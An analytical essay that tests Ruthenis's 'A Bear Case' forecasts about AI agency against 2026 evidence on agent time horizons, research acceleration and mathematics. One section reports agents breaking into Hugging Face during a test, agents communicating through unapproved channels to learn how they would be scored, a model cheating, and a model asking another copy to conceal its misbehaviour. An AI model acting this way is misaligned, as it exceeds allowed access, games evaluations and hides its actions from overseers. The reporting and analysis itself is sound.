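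The table also allows a rough test of Ruthenis's explanation for failure. If an agent were equally likely to go wrong in each hour of work, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. An agent that completed 46% of the shorter tasks would then complete about 21% of the longer ones (0.46²), but OpenAI's agents completed 35%. For March, the same calculation gives about 5%, but the agents completed 13%. Length therefore seems to matter less than it would if each extra hour carried the same risk of losing direction, and the kind of work seems to matter a great deal. The comparison isn't conclusive, because OpenAI's staff may have handed over long tasks mostly when those tasks were routine.

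### How large the gap is

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon are 41 times as long as his figure for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam thinks these figures discredit the popular charts.

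Part of this gap comes from measuring different people's time. An expert in the relevant field may work up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whom METR times, so an hour of an OpenAI researcher's work could equal ten hours on METR's scale. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is only about three or four times, or seven to eight months of progress if time horizons double every four months.

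Naam's stronger point is that, by his estimate, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts, so the gap between real work and benchmarks was widening. But *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's figures, notes the company's warning that staff may have changed the tasks they assign as models improved, which could explain some of the difference. If researchers give a better agent harder work, its success rate can stay flat while its abilities grow. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled in seven months, so progress does not seem to have stalled.

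The measured horizon also depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Fitting a METR-style curve to OpenAI's two October values gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, many times longer than Naam's 80% horizon. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so an agent can complete a fair number of long tasks and still be unreliable on short ones. The 80% figure is more useful to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but the long tasks that models complete matter more for judging whether they can stay on course at all.

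### Work that requires judgment

METR's November update included open-ended tasks as well as longer ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

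METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But the same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if the bar was lower than real usefulness, though the article doesn't explain this. Models seem to have improved at work that no program can check, but they are still not good at it.

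A commenter under *A Bear Case* had predicted that evaluators would have trouble here, because tasks that are easy to check make good benchmarks and models soon do well on them, while researchers rarely use tasks that are hard to check. He suggested having models play unfamiliar games against average people, find and complete paid jobs on freelancing websites, or study for a degree at a remote university. A METR researcher replied that he would very much like to measure the first two, but that a degree takes people years and would be much harder to test. ARC-AGI-3 has since tested models on unfamiliar games. Paid freelance work would be a better test of general agency, because the agent would have to find out what a client wanted and the client would have no reason to accept bad work.

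### What people still do

A success is weaker evidence of an agent's independence if a person had to help. In September 2026 Help Net Security, covering OpenAI's first report on the subject, said that over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. A success rate that combined tasks done with and without help would therefore have made the agents look much more independent than they were. The November figures of 46% and 35% are more informative because they describe tasks that agents completed alone.

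People at OpenAI also supply most of the important ideas. According to the Russian report, researchers who worked on safety and on the later stages of training said people came up with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, although models helped carry them out. Some specialists in the first stage of training said they had developed certain solutions together with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Staff still thought they were better than the models at recognising promising research directions, though one said he wasn't at all sure this would last.

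OpenAI's researchers find the agents valuable. In October the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of computation a day at the company's list prices. Researchers were also asked what they would give up to keep leading agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. But people also value tools that have no agency, so these answers are better evidence that the agents are useful than that they are autonomous.

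The situation at Anthropic appears similar. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that progress there had roughly doubled in speed, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. But Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting research, not making fully autonomous contributions, though they saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these polls as very weak evidence.

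Readers can't check much of this for themselves. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research with less human direction. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two case studies can't establish a success rate, but they suggest that an agent can complete a long chain of technical work and still fail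 to produce something that people in the field accept.

That agrees with Karpathy's remark in February that coding agents had become more coherent and tenacious, and with complaints about later models. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wanted and often does more than the task required. This is his opinion and his reading of other users' reactions. If he is right, the model can easily keep working but has trouble staying on the right thing. Ruthenis's definition of agency requires both.

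### Initiative that nobody requested

Agents have also shown initiative that their developers didn't want. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were trying more to find out how the test would be scored than to steal the answers.

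This incident is stronger evidence of competence than a high benchmark score in one respect, because nobody had scripted cooperation between the agents and the developers had tried to prevent it. The agents had to make contact, share what they had learned and act on information from others. In 2023, BabyAGI couldn't get past the first item on its own task list. But the agents in the incident were working in cybersecurity, where companies train models extensively, so it doesn't show that they could organise themselves as well to run a shop or a laboratory.

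The incident is weaker evidence that the agents had goals of their own. If METR is right about the motive, the agents were still trying to succeed in the test, and finding out about the scoring was a subgoal. Agents also set subgoals when they decide to read a file before editing it. The subgoals in this incident were far more ambitious and violated OpenAI's limits, but the agents didn't need an aim independent of the assignment to pursue them. RL that rewards scores could produce this behaviour, as could imitation of people who work around obstacles, and the incident alone isn't enough to tell which was responsible.

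GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating fits the same pattern. METR also reports that OpenAI shared incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of its misbehaviour. Concealment is closer to what people fear from a system with its own goals, but, like cheating, it can help a model score well if being caught would lower its score. Agents that pursued the same aim across unrelated assignments, even when this reduced their scores, would be better evidence of independent goals.

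Even if the July agents had goals only in the thin sense of pursuing a score, one could still conclude that they showed initiative and persistence. That behaviour is hard to reconcile with Ruthenis's claim that language models contain no seed of autonomy, unless he attributes everything that mattered to the agents' training.

### Ruthenis's predictions

*A Bear Case* contains several predictions that later events can test, and Ruthenis added the one about a fixed horizon in the comments.

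| Prediction from March 2025 | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4.5 less than GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 | Undecided |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 will bring nothing paradigm-shifting | Contradicted |
| RL will make models reliable in some fixed environments | Borne out |
| Those models will reliably fail outside such environments | Contradicted |
| RL won't meaningfully generalise beyond work that is easy to check | Undecided |
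| Agents will have a fixed horizon that takes steeply more computing power to extend | Undecided |
| Models will raise productivity mostly as tools | Borne out so far |
| Current methods won't lead to AGI or broad-scope agents | Undecided |
| Longer reasoning won't solve mathematics | Undecided |

Ruthenis's prediction about GPT-5 is hard to score because it concerned the gains from training a larger model to predict more text, and he expected OpenAI to give the name "GPT-5" to a combination of its existing products instead. GPT-5's horizon was over three hours, compared with 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, but that difference includes the effects of RL, so it doesn't show how much came from using a larger model and more text.

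He could defend his prediction about GPT-6 in the same way. But he expected these models to bring "subtle quality-of-life improvements and meaningless benchmark jumps", which describes GPT-6 Astra poorly. It can reportedly complete week-long software tasks, and it did far better on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games than any model had six months earlier. His prediction holds only if it is limited to text prediction, and in that form it would not have helped anyone judge how capable the next models would be.

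Astra's success at the games also contradicts the prediction that RL-trained models would reliably fail outside their training environments. Small models trained in a single environment came close to failing that reliably, but the prediction also covered models trained in many environments. Astra may have been trained on similar games, which would make its success less impressive.

The evidence is more evenly balanced for work that is hard to check. Models still do badly on METR's evaluation-design task after more than a year of heavy spending on RL, which supports Ruthenis. But they have improved from clearly below the bar to borderline above it, which counts against him. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, so Ruthenis's prediction may stay undecided for some time.

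Ruthenis's claim of a fixed horizon is that agents can only complete tasks up to a certain length, and that extending this length takes much more training computation. The limit hasn't yet appeared on METR's software tasks, where the horizon has kept doubling every few months. METR's data don't show how much computation each doubling takes, because they plot horizons against the date and not against training computation. The horizon could be doubling steadily because extending it takes little computation, or because it takes a lot and companies have increased their spending fast enough to supply it. If the second explanation is right, the trend should slow once spending can't keep growing at the same rate. Deciding between the two would require comparing the horizons of models trained with known amounts of RL.

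The prediction that models would mostly be tools has held up at OpenAI and Anthropic, where people choose the research directions and agents do a growing part of the work. It could fail soon, since Anthropic's staff expect autonomous contributions to become more important. The prediction about AGI has no deadline before the 2030s, and readers disagreed about what could refute it earlier. When one reader asked Ruthenis what would change his mind, Ruthenis linked to a list of conditions. A critic complained that a model meeting them would practically be AGI already. Another reader defended the list because researchers had often mistaken narrow skills such as chess for signs of general intelligence. But he accepted that, as a result, nobody might be able to tell AGI was close until the last moment.

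Mathematics matters most for scoring Ruthenis's predictions, because he said the others might not hold if it were solved. He didn't define "solved". By late 2026, OpenAI had announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. By then, Zvi had also mentioned, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a claimed proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but Zvi had not yet examined the claim.

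Even if both results hold up, models can solve famous problems without having solved mathematics. Ruthenis expected that faster checking of conjectures would not lead to new paradigms, and there is still little evidence that models can open up new fields. His exception for solved mathematics therefore doesn't clearly apply yet, but it is much closer to applying than he expected. If it does apply, it suspends his forecasts rather than refuting them, so his successes would no longer count in his favour either. Anyone who thinks mathematics is nearly solved should give little weight to his remaining predictions, including that models will stay tools.
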